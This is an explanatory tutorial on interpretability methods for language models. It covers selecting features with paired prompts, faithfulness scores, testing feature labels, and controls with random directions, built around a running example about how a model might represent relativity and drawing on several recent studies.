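*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the measurements on the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so neurons affect its predictions mostly when they are strongly active. In the same study, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy.

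Cammarata himself says the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. He contrasts it with a 2023 OpenAI project that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his Substack, thezvi, that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mowshowitz calls the work solid but in some ways overstated. The 95% comes from an easy test, since a description that says "relativity" would separate a neuron's passages from random text even if the neuron responded to Einstein or to physics in general. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

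Older evidence suggests that features and neurons often don't match. Templeton and colleagues sampled features from their smallest dictionary and found that 82% of them did not correlate above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. In random samples, neurons also looked less interpretable than features. Both results come from one 2024 model, and a feature that matches no single neuron could still match a combination of several.

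For a claim about relativity, it matters more that a concept can involve many neurons even if each neuron has only one job. If neurons are as narrow as Cammarata suggests, dozens of them may each handle some part of relativity, and researchers would still have to find them. The sensible choice at present is to run the same selection method on both features and neurons. Arora and colleagues ask for this comparison whenever someone proposes a new kind of dictionary. It takes little extra work because the method is the same for both.

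### Selecting features with paired prompts

Marks and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and need different answers, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For relativity, an Einstein–Newton pair, such as the moving-clock question with numbered options, can serve the same purpose.

The next step is to reduce the model's answer to one number, the output margin m. Here m is the log ratio of the probability of Einstein's answer to that of Newton's. In the earlier invented example, m was 2.89.

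To measure a feature's effect on m exactly, one would run Einstein's prompt with the feature patched to its value on Newton's prompt. That takes a separate run for each feature, which is slow when one layer's dictionary has 262,000 of them. Marks and colleagues therefore use an estimate that covers all features at once, from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradients:

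estimated effect = gradient of m × (value on Newton's prompt − value on Einstein's prompt)

The gradient is the rate at which m changes when the feature's activation on Einstein's prompt changes slightly. To use invented numbers, suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on Einstein's prompt and 1 on Newton's, and the gradient is 0.5. The estimated effect of patching the feature is 0.5 × (1 − 4) = −1.5. Patching it should therefore lower m from 2.89 to 1.39, making "slow" about 4 times as probable as "at the same rate" instead of 18 times. If a second feature had the same effect and the two effects added up, patching both would lower m to −0.11, and Newton's answer, "at the same rate", would become slightly more probable than "slow".

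The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant from 4 to 1. If it rises along the way and averages 0.7, a better estimate is 0.7 × (−3) = −2.1. To account for such changes, Marks and colleagues average the gradient at ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. They found that the single-gradient estimate works well except in the earliest parts of the model, where it is too low. In case studies by Templeton and colleagues, a similar estimate had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects of ablation. That is good enough to make a shortlist, but a researcher should patch the shortlisted features before claiming that they have an effect.

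The last step is to average each feature's effect over all pairs and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The same kind of estimate works for the connections between features. Averaging can hide a feature that matters for only one kind of question. If there are equal numbers of five kinds of question, a feature with an effect of −3 on the clock questions and none on the others averages −0.6, and a threshold of 1 would exclude it. For a theory with several consequences, applying the threshold to each kind of question separately is safer.

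### What this selection can miss or add

The formula gives an effect of zero to any feature that has the same value on both prompts, however much the model depends on it. For example, a feature for moving clocks could be active at 4 on both. The selected set therefore contains the features that distinguish Einstein's prompts from Newton's and omits shared features the model also uses to answer them. For single prompts, Marks and colleagues replace the second prompt's value with zero. With the same gradient of 0.5, the moving-clock feature gets an effect of 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2. Running both versions shows which features separate the theories and which supply shared material.

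Features for anything else that differs between the prompts can also enter the set. If the only difference is the name, features for Einstein the person will probably have some of the largest effects. The nameless prompts avoid this, but one half mentions the speed of light and the other mentions time, so features for light may enter the set. A feature that passes the threshold on both the named and nameless pairs is a better candidate than one that passes on only one kind.

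Marks and colleagues show that a person can sometimes remove such unwanted features afterwards. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender always matched profession. On balanced data, where it no longer did, the classifier was right about profession only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. They then found the features with the largest effects and ablated those that a person judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Someone could remove features for Einstein's life from a relativity set in the same way. Marks and colleagues could use balanced data to check the person's judgment, but for relativity the check would have to use the prompts about biography and the nameless prompts.

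### Faithfulness and what remains without the set

A large effect for each member doesn't show that the set accounts for the model's answers. To test this, Marks and colleagues set every unit outside the set to its average value and measure the margin again. They compare it with the full model and with a model in which every unit is at its average:

faithfulness = (m with only the set − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

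In an invented example, the average margin on Einstein's prompts is 2.9 for the full model, 0.1 with none of the features and 2.2 with only those in the set. Faithfulness is then (2.2 − 0.1) / (2.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, where the ideal is 1. The score can exceed 1 if the set leaves out features that push towards Newton's answer.

To find what the set has missed, researchers ablate the set, leave everything else (the complement) working, and repeat the calculation. If the margin is then 0.8, the complement scores (0.8 − 0.1) / 2.8 = 0.25. Researchers call a set complete when its complement scores close to the ideal of 0. The two scores don't have to add up to 1. A set with a faithfulness of 0.75 could have a complement that scores 0.9. The model could then get nearly the same answers without the set, which would support "takes part in" but not "depends on".

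"With nothing" is a slightly misleading name, because the averages keep whatever the prompts have in common. If every prompt in the average asks about moving clocks, the features for clocks and motion stay near their normal values even when they are outside the set. The set then only has to supply what shifts the answer towards Einstein. A faithfulness of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean the set contains three quarters of what the model uses to answer questions about clocks, let alone three quarters of what it knows about relativity. Averages over varied text would make the test harder, but they could also disrupt how the model processes the question.

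Raising the threshold leaves fewer units, which makes the circuit easier to read but means it explains less of the behaviour. For verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues chose a threshold high enough to leave 86 units, few enough for people to label. That circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. Because the readable circuit was not the faithful one, anyone who publishes a circuit diagram should report the faithfulness score for the circuit it shows.

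The units also included the dictionaries' errors, because these made up 1–15% of the variance in activations. Removing the residual stream's errors severely disrupted the model, so part of the computation had no label. However, ablating a few of the circuit's other units destroyed performance even with every error left in place, which suggests that the errors couldn't do the task alone. A relativity set should get both tests. If its score collapses without the errors, the score depends partly on unlabelled computation.

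### A worked example with countries, words and verbs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, use intervention at a later stage. They first group features that are active together and then test the groups. Their main model is Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer's residual stream. A typical prompt gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and then asks for the capital of China. For each prompt, they:

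1. keep the features that are among the five most active in their layer on at least one token;
2. connect features in neighbouring layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens;
3. drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text;
4. treat each group of features that are still connected as one component;
5. ablate each component and measure how much the probabilities of the next token change.

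Usually two or three components had much larger effects than the rest. Deciding what they represented took some manual work. The Neuronpedia labels often didn't help. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some components for "beautiful" included features about Scotland.

Ablation was more informative for countries. The unmodified model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After ablation of the China component, "Madrid" came first with 39%, followed by Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin. The model still answered with a capital, but no longer with that of the country in the question. Ablating the component for capitals instead raised the probability of country names. Deng and colleagues then kept only the China features that appeared in all three kinds of question about China, on its capital, currency and language.

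They next tried to make the model answer a question the prompt hadn't asked. On prompts with new wording and no worked examples, they ablated the component for China, for example, and amplified the one for Nigeria. They call the country the concept and the kind of question the relation. The table shows how often the model gave the answer for the amplified components.

| What they changed | Country facts | Translation of words | Changes to verbs |
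| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The concept, such as China to Nigeria | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation, such as capital to language | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both at once | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The paper's headline figures, up to 98% for one change and up to 90% for both, are the highest values in this table. The method mostly failed on the verb tasks, which included synonyms, antonyms and past tenses. Some failures suggest what a component actually represented. For example, when the model should have given the past tense of "sink", it sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", so the component may have represented words that begin with S.

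The successes with countries go beyond single memorised answers. When the prompt asked for China's main language and the intervention replaced China with Nigeria, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%, and the next candidates included Yoruba and Igbo, which are also widely spoken in Nigeria. The same component also worked for capitals and currencies. A concept should be reusable in this way, and such reuse is better evidence than an effect on a single question.

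A group of features also worked better than one. Using only the feature with the largest effect gave success rates of 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole components. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model spreads concepts over groups of features. The difference supports this, but a single feature was enough in most cases.

Specificity was good for country components and poor for verb components. Ablating the country components left accuracy at 100% on verb tasks and on questions about other countries or other facts, and at 93% on translation. Ablating translation components left accuracy on other translations at 83%. Ablating verb components reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation, so those components evidently did something more general than represent a verb.

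The measurements have some problems. The intervention replaced each layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which removes the error term as well as the ablated features. The perfect scores on unrelated tasks suggest that this did little harm. Deng and colleagues also revised the lists of acceptable answers after looking at intermediate results, and the lists are generous in places, with "destination" accepted as a synonym for "sink". Changing the country left the right answer to some questions the same, because France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and English counts as the language of Nigeria, the UK and the USA. According to the tables for their repeat with the larger Gemma 2 9B, this affects 12 of the 270 tests that change only the country, too few to explain the 93% success rate there.

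Every prompt contains the country's name, which is a more serious problem for a claim about concepts. Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, where the model has done little to combine a word with its context, so they probably include features for the word itself. The grouping method makes this more likely. If two features are active only on the same single token of a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1 whatever they represent, so features for the word "China", the country and Asia could all end up in one component. Prompts that describe the country without naming it, for example by mentioning the Great Wall, would help separate them.

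The results therefore support claim B for countries, and the ablations on questions the model had answered correctly give some support to C. They don't support D, since knowing a country involves much more than knowing its capital, currency and language. The results may also depend on the type of dictionary. When Deng and colleagues tried the translation task with transcoders for the same model, the success rate was only about 27%. The Gemma relativity features also come from transcoders, so work that starts from them may have the same problem.

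The same design could work for relativity, with the theory as the concept and the kind of question as the relation. One could use the questions about clocks and ships to find one component for Einstein's theory and another for Newton's. Ablating the first and amplifying the second should then change the answers about the train and the heated box, which weren't used to select the components. Gemma 2 2B may be too weak for these questions. Deng and colleagues had to drop a planned task about Nobel Prize winners because the model couldn't answer accurately. Prompts that don't name the theory would also be harder for the method, because no single token stands for the theory. Features for it might be active at different points in the text, fall below the correlation threshold of 0.9 and never join into one component. If a component appeared only when the prompt included the word "Einstein", the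 simplest explanation would be that it represents the name.

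## Checking the labels on the member features

A label is only a guess about a feature, usually made by a language model from a handful of examples. Most people would still start by reading the labels on a component's features to decide whether it represents the theory or the name.

### How a model writes a label

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes the usual labelling method, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2023. They showed GPT-4 the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and asked what the passages had in common. Researchers now label dictionary features the same way. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give the labelling model five passages and the words the feature most promotes and suppresses. Some researchers also show the model passages on which the feature is inactive.

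Five passages about relativity will probably all be about physics and mention Einstein, so the labels "relativity", "Einstein" and "physics" would all fit. Passages where the feature is inactive help the model choose between these labels only if they include near misses, such as an account of Einstein's childhood. Passages about football and cookery don't rule out any of the three.

### What the strongest passages hide

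In an invented example, a feature labelled "relativity" is active on 1,000 passages from a collection that contains 400 passages about relativity:

| Passages | About relativity | About something else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 100 on which the feature is most active | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| The other 900 on which it is active | 205 | 695 | 900 |
| Passages on which it is inactive | 100 | all the rest | |

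Precision is the share of the feature's active passages that fit the label. It is 0.95 for the strongest 100 passages but only 0.30 for all 1,000. Recall is the share of fitting passages on which the feature is active, here 300 of 400, or 0.75. Someone who reads only the top 100 would think the label is nearly perfect, because they wouldn't see the 695 weaker activations on other subjects or the 100 relativity passages on which the feature is inactive. If most of the 695 are about Einstein's life, "Einstein" is the better label.

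For the same reason, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies that ask people to rate a label against the strongest examples. By the definitions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), this label has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.30. Some papers swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the feature's activity, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

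A bad label can score well on either number alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a neuron in an image model that activates only on pets. The label "animal" covers every image that activates the neuron, but also many that don't. The label "dog" covers only images that activate it, but misses the cats. Only "pet" scores well on both numbers. Similarly, "physics" could cover nearly all of a relativity feature's activations, and the feature could always respond to "time dilation", without either label being right.

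One reason to weight passages by activation is that ablating a weakly active feature changes little. Suppose the feature's average activation is 20 on the top 100 passages and 2 on the others, whatever their subject. Relativity passages then account for 2,310 out of a total activation of 3,800, or 61%. That is higher than the 30% obtained by counting all passages equally, but still far below the 95% among the top 100. Weak activations can also be the ones that matter for a particular claim. If the feature is only weakly active on the questions about clocks and trains, its behaviour on encyclopaedia articles about Einstein is little evidence of what it does on those questions.

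### Can someone else use the label?

In a detection test, a second model has to use only the feature's label to pick out the passages on which the feature is active. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) ran this test on descriptions of clinical trials, as part of a method for predicting trial outcomes. The features came from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. Simple classifiers had selected them as useful for predicting whether a trial would be completed or how many people would take part.

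For each feature, one model saw six passages where the feature was most active and six where it was inactive, and proposed two names. Shen used a second set of trials to choose between the names and a third to test the chosen one. In the final test, another model was given only the name and sorted ten active and ten inactive passages. The name passed if the sorting had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.7, which here means at most three mistakes in 20. Coin flips would pass about once in 800 attempts.

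The active passages in the standard test were those with the strongest activations. In the harder test, they ranged evenly from weak to strong.

| What the names describe | Completion, standard | Completion, harder | Size, standard | Size, harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary features | 46% | 25% | 38% | 16% |
| "Neurons" | 25% | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

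The "neurons" here are the 4,096 coordinates of the layer's activation vector, so the results don't bear on the dispute about MLP neurons. The random directions are more informative because nobody trained them to represent anything, yet a fifth of them got a name that passed the standard test for trial completion. So even for an arbitrary direction, the strongest examples can have enough in common for a model to name it. On the harder test for trial completion, nearly all the random directions failed, but so did three quarters of the trained features. For trial size, the difference from "neurons" on the harder test could be chance, since there were only 28 of them.

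The comparison also favoured the dictionary. For trial completion, Shen chose its 162 features from a pool of 1,600 that had already passed a similar test with twelve passages, while the other two groups were not filtered this way. More than half of the 162 then failed the standard test with their new names, which suggests that passing once is weak evidence that a name is accurate. In the earlier round, only 16% of 11,082 named features had passed. These results all come from one dictionary and one kind of text.

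### Strength, new text and neighbouring features

In simulation, a more demanding test than detection, the second model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so scale doesn't affect it. If the real activations are 0, 0, 2 and 4, a prediction of 0, 0, 5 and 10 gets a perfect score. Shen reports average correlations of 0.55 for dictionary features and 0.43 for random directions on trial completion.

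A label can get a decent score without identifying which words activate the feature. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) calculated that a predictor given only each passage's average activation would score 0.288 on OpenAI's collection of neurons, whereas GPT-4's published predictions score 0.160. A "relativity" label could therefore get credit for identifying physics passages even if the feature responds only to the name "Einstein" inside them.

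In a generation test, a model writes new passages from a feature's label, and researchers check whether the passages activate the feature. This catches labels that are too broad. If the label is "physics" but the feature represents relativity, new text about magnets won't activate it. The test needs a comparison with text written for other labels, because some directions are active on almost anything. Shen counted how often passages written for a different feature's name activated a feature above half its usual maximum. The rate was 36–66% for random directions and "neurons", and 2–4% for dictionary features. A better measure is how often a feature is more active on a passage written for its own name than on one written for another. On trial completion, dictionary features scored 0.76 by this measure and random directions scored 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5.

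For relativity, some of the generated passages should avoid the theory's name, like the nameless prompts.

None of these tests measures what the feature does to the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On other prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", and it is most active on a "the" just before "capital". A better label is "about to say 'capital'". Chen also points out that a label can get a high simulation score and still miss what a unit causes. Researchers can test a label against the output by amplifying or ablating the feature and checking whether the words that change are those the label predicts. A feature may need two labels, one for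 what activates it and one for what it promotes.

The label should also distinguish the feature from similar ones. To check this, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder negative examples, passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For a relativity feature, such passages might activate a feature for Einstein or for Newtonian mechanics. A label that fits both features equally well doesn't describe what is particular to either. The study also draws its active examples from the whole range of activation, and has two models from different companies write labels and test each other's.

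### How far to trust the scores

The way researchers build test passages can give away the answer. Chen examined the fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia for the labels of 500 random GPT-2 Small features. Fuzzing is a variant of detection in which some tokens are marked and the scoring model judges whether they fit the label. In 91% of the active examples, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cut the passage around it. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the labels.

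Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked. If the marks on inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule scores 0.880 and no longer clearly beats the models. The models also showed no sign of using the shortcut, though only 16 examples per model could have revealed it. The labels may still be good, but a high score on these examples is weak evidence of that.

A simple control is to repeat the test with labels from other features. When Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random positions, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. That gap is good evidence that the labels contain information about their features. A relativity feature's own label should score much better than "tennis" on the same passages.

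Scores can also change with the random choice of examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between features. For detection, the most stable of their four tests, this share was 18% in one model and 7% in another when only the random choice of examples changed. The average score hardly moved, but the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. When the labels were reworded instead, the shares were 82% and 93%. A low share doesn't show that every individual score is mostly noise, because the share would also be low if the features were all about equally easy to label. But a feature's score on one sample is not a good enough reason to include it in a relativity set or leave it out.

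### Turning a reading into a measurement

Even with many samples, a statement such as "this neuron responds to relativity" is incomplete unless it specifies the text and the size of the response relative to the neuron's usual activity. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes a way to supply both for the model's own MLP neurons, using Python constructs such as the for loop. Wilam lists properties of the surrounding code, such as variable names and length, and generates prompts in which these properties occur as often as they do in a large collection of real code.

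There are three sets of prompts. Set A has the construct in its proper role. Set B has the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code. A neuron's entry in the profile is:

(average activation on A − average activation on B) / usual spread of its activation on C

In an invented example, a neuron averages 3.1 on A and 1.1 on B, with a usual spread of 0.8. Its entry is (3.1 − 1.1) / 0.8 = 2.5. Subtracting removes the word's own contribution, leaving the neuron's response to the role. Dividing by the spread makes neurons with different scales comparable.

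Wilam then generates a second batch of prompts with the same core examples in new surroundings, and uses the distance between the two profiles as the unit of noise:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. If cos is 0.98, d is 0.2, so a difference of 0.6 between the profiles of two constructs is three noise units. The method has nine checks, two of which a profile must pass before anyone interprets it. The profile must be larger than those from shuffling the A and B labels, and larger than the difference between two halves of the same set. The other seven checks limit what one can conclude. In one of them, giving the surrounding properties different frequencies shifted the profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, so the choice of prompts can matter more than the noise.

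For the word "relativity", set A could contain uses that refer to the physics, and set B uses that refer to Escher's print or cultural relativism. Profiling the theory itself is harder, because Wilam reads activations at the first token of the construct, and a question about moving clocks has no such token. Activations could be read at the end of the question instead, but then A and B would no longer share a word that the subtraction can remove. People would also have to judge whether a passage is about relativity, whereas Python's grammar determines whether "for" begins a loop. Even a perfect profile describes only when neurons respond, so it supports claim A.

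### Labels that almost fit

Some labels fail because the feature represents something slightly different from a human concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the concept and the feature as sets of inputs and compare them. Their weakest kind of match, detection, requires the feature to be active on every input in the concept, which is stricter than the test also called detection. Separation also requires the feature to be inactive on all other inputs in the data. Approximation extends the comparison to inputs outside the data. The invented relativity feature fails even detection, because it is inactive on 100 passages that belong to the concept.

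They tested this on 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with the first letter of a word as the concept. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features roughly matched their letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and features in general tended to be active on words with their letter as the second letter. "Has b near the start" would be a better label than "begins with b". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score over the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. If held-out examples come from the same narrow selection as the examples used to write the label, they can therefore miss the same exceptions.

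Overlap with neighbouring features explains some of the gaps. In one dictionary, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with that letter. A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but also on "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s". Absorption can therefore involve two features that partly overlap, neither of which matches a concept people have a word for, as well as a narrow concept inside a broad one. A "relativity" feature could similarly represent something like "famous physics that sounds paradoxical" and also cover part of quantum mechanics.

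### From member labels to a label for the set

Even if every label in a selected set passes every test, the set still needs its own label, and one can't simply infer it from the features' labels. In another invented example, three features have the accurate labels "Einstein", "clocks" and "speed of light". Each is active on hundreds of passages, most of them unrelated to relativity. All three are active together on 60 passages, and 54 of those are about relativity. The combination indicates relativity with a precision of 0.90, although none of the labels mentions it.

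Zhang and colleagues found real combinations of this kind. One feature was active on forms of "add" and another on verbs for sorting, and the tokens that activated both fitted the description "add, insert, delete" with an F1 score of 0.94. A simple rule fitted 31% of the overlaps they examined, but others had no apparent meaning. Combinations can be more precise because, in the basic kind of sparse autoencoder, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. A single feature therefore can't isolate a concept surrounded by others, but several together can. For one such concept in artificial data, F1 rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven.

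Accurate labels can also make a set of features seem to represent more than it does. Features labelled "time dilation", "length contraction" and "mass and energy" look like the theory of relativity together, but the set may contribute nothing to the model's answer to the question about the lamps on the train. Each feature might also work only on its own kind of question, without the model ever connecting them. Labelling the set "the theory of relativity" makes a claim about what the features cover and do together, and testing each label separately doesn't check that claim.

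In one approach, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort a circuit's features into groups, then gave each group a label based on its members' labels. They tested whether a model given a group's label could pick out the one group member among ten feature descriptions, and the five passages out of ten that activated a member.

| Groups | Finds the member feature | Sorts the passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
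| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Made by the model, from the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first column is weak evidence about the features, because it compares the group's label with descriptions like those the label summarises. The second is more convincing because it uses real passages, but the other five passages came from features the method had left ungrouped, which probably made them easy to tell apart. Recognising passages that activate at least one member also doesn't show what the members do together. For questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the state or country in 97 of 100 cases, and amplifying or suppressing these groups changed the probability of the right answer as expected. On arithmetic, the method's group labels were too coarse to capture the known steps.

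Birardi and Paulo avoid written member labels and group features by how they behave. Their method, probe prompting, has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, with similar wording.
2. For each feature, the researchers record where it is most active in each prompt and how widely its activity spreads.
3. Fixed rules use this record to decide whether the feature detects one word, detects several related words, responds to a relation, or promotes a coming word.
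4. Features with the same role and the same key word form a group, such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

They tested the groups by suppressing those for one answer and amplifying those for another. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, this made the model name the intended capital 72.8% of the time, much more often than changing random features did. The same method succeeded in 77.8% of cases for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These figures are generous, because each pair's result is the best across seven combinations of groups and several amplification strengths. When the target was always Austin, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and groups made by people succeeded for 38. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) has since adopted the grouping procedure.

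The swaps show that the groups affect the answer (claim B), but they are weaker evidence that the groups' names are correct. Amplifying features that promote the word "Austin" should produce "Austin" whether or not the model has represented Texas as an intermediate step. The rules also require each group to be named after a word in the prompts, so a group for a theory that no prompt names would be named after something else, such as "clock".

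For relativity, one could keep the idea but sort features by the kinds of prompt that activate them. The activations here are invented, and all three features could have the label "relativity" on Neuronpedia:

| Feature | Einstein's half of a pair | Same inference without the names | Escher's print | Einstein's biography | Name from behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | possibly the theory |
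| 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | the word |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Einstein |

Feature 1 is labeled only "possibly" because it could also represent fast motion or light. Newton's half of each pair and the questions about nearby physics would help rule out those alternatives. Testing groups of features sorted this way requires new prompts, because a group chosen for being inactive on Escher's print will pass a test about that print.

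## Controls that rule out other explanations of the effect

Suppose ablating a set of features chosen this way makes the model worse at Einstein's half of the pairs on new prompts. The drop could still have causes other than a concept of relativity. Removing any dozen active features might disturb the model, or the set might represent physics in general. A control tests one of these rival explanations with a comparison in which the same drop should appear if that explanation is right.

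### A worked calculation

In an invented example, the margin is between Einstein's answer and Newton's on questions about relativity, and between the right answer and a wrong one on questions about nearby physics. Ablating the selected set lowers the margin by 2.0 on the relativity questions and by 0.4 on the nearby physics questions. Ablating matched random sets lowers it by an average of 0.5 and 0.3, respectively.

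| | Relativity | Nearby physics | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected set | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Matched random sets | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The specific effect is (2.0 − 0.5) − (0.4 − 0.3) = 1.4. Using only one control would overstate it. Subtracting only the random sets gives 1.5, which includes 0.1 that also appears on nearby physics. Subtracting only nearby physics gives 1.6, which includes 0.2 that arises because the relativity questions are easier to disrupt, whatever one removes.

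The average over random sets isn't enough to judge the result, because some random sets do more damage than others. It is better to calculate the last column for each random set separately and count how many reach 1.6. If none of k random sets reaches 1.6, the chance of the selected set ranking first by luck is 1/(k + 1). That is 25% with three random sets, about 5% with 20 and about 1% with 100.

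### Damage that any edit would cause

Random control sets that match the selected set only in the number of features are useless here. In a dictionary of 262,000 features with 20 active per token, a random set of 12 contains on average 12 × 20 / 262,000, or about 0.001, features active at a given token. Nearly every such set leaves the model unchanged, so almost any selected set would have a larger effect. The control features have to be active on the same prompts as the selected features. They should also move the activations about as far, which depends on each feature's activation multiplied by the length of its direction.

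Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for features behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models. They edited one feature at a time and, as a control, did the same with random features that were active on the test questions. When they edited features in the question or the answer options, the selected features changed the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random features. After they adjusted for the size and context of each edit, this difference remained for the answer options but not for the question. At the last token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect, 0.237 compared with 0.154. Without the control, the 0.154 would have looked like a success.

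A random control can also show that a field's usual measure of success is too weak. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to stop models from revealing personal data. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. Testing these four kinds of data at three layers per model gave 36 cases. In each case, they picked the dictionary feature whose edit most lowered the log-probability of the personal data. The edit subtracts twice the feature's contribution from the activation. The control moves the activation the same distance at the same tokens, but in a random direction.

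The edit worked in 17 of the 36 cases by the usual measure, which here was a fall in log-probability of at least 0.3. Lee and colleagues then added two requirements. The personal data had to move down the model's ranking of possible tokens, because a token can become less probable and still come first. Both effects also had to be at least five times as large as those of the random directions. Only one case passed, a feature for names in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Five times is a strict and somewhat arbitrary limit, but only three cases passed when Lee and colleagues lowered it to two.

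Random directions can be a weak control, because a model's activations may hardly vary along them. For some cases, Lee and colleagues therefore also used the directions of 20 other features from the same dictionary. In layer 8 of Llama, the selected feature had a larger effect on names than the random directions did, but 14 of the 20 other features had a larger effect than the selected one. In the one case that had passed, none of the 20 had an effect comparable to the selected feature's. Editing the selected feature in that case also changed accuracy on three tests of medical and general knowledge by at most one point. In two of the failed cases, the edit lowered accuracy by 12 to 34 points, which suggests that it damaged the model in general.

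Subtracting the random effect can mislead too. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for representations of 17 broad categories of disease in 11 open models. They gave each model a hospital discharge summary and asked it to choose the category from a lettered list. Adding the right category's direction to the activations raised the probability of the right letter in every model, though for two of them the confidence interval includes zero. These are five of the results, in percentage points:

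| Model | Rise with the right category's direction | Rise after subtracting the effect of random directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In the first model, random directions account for about a third of the rise. In the pretrained Gemma 3 4B, the right direction barely raised the probability, but random directions lowered it by about 3.5 points. The specific effect, which is the rise minus the change from random directions, is therefore seven times the rise. Reports of a specific effect should give both numbers used in the subtraction.

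The task's answer list, as printed in the paper, gives the wrong range of diagnosis codes for 11 of the 17 categories. For example, it lists circulatory diseases as 460–519 when their codes are 390–459. These errors may have made the models less accurate, but they shouldn't favour the right category's direction over a random one.

### The best of many features

A search through a large dictionary will find features that seem to matter even if none does. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 features are active somewhere in the selection prompts and none affects the answers, but their estimated effects vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, about 13 features will still seem to lower the margin by more than 0.3. If the effects added up, the top 12 together should appear to lower it by at least 3.6, more than the model's margin of 2.9, but on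 new prompts they would have no effect on average.

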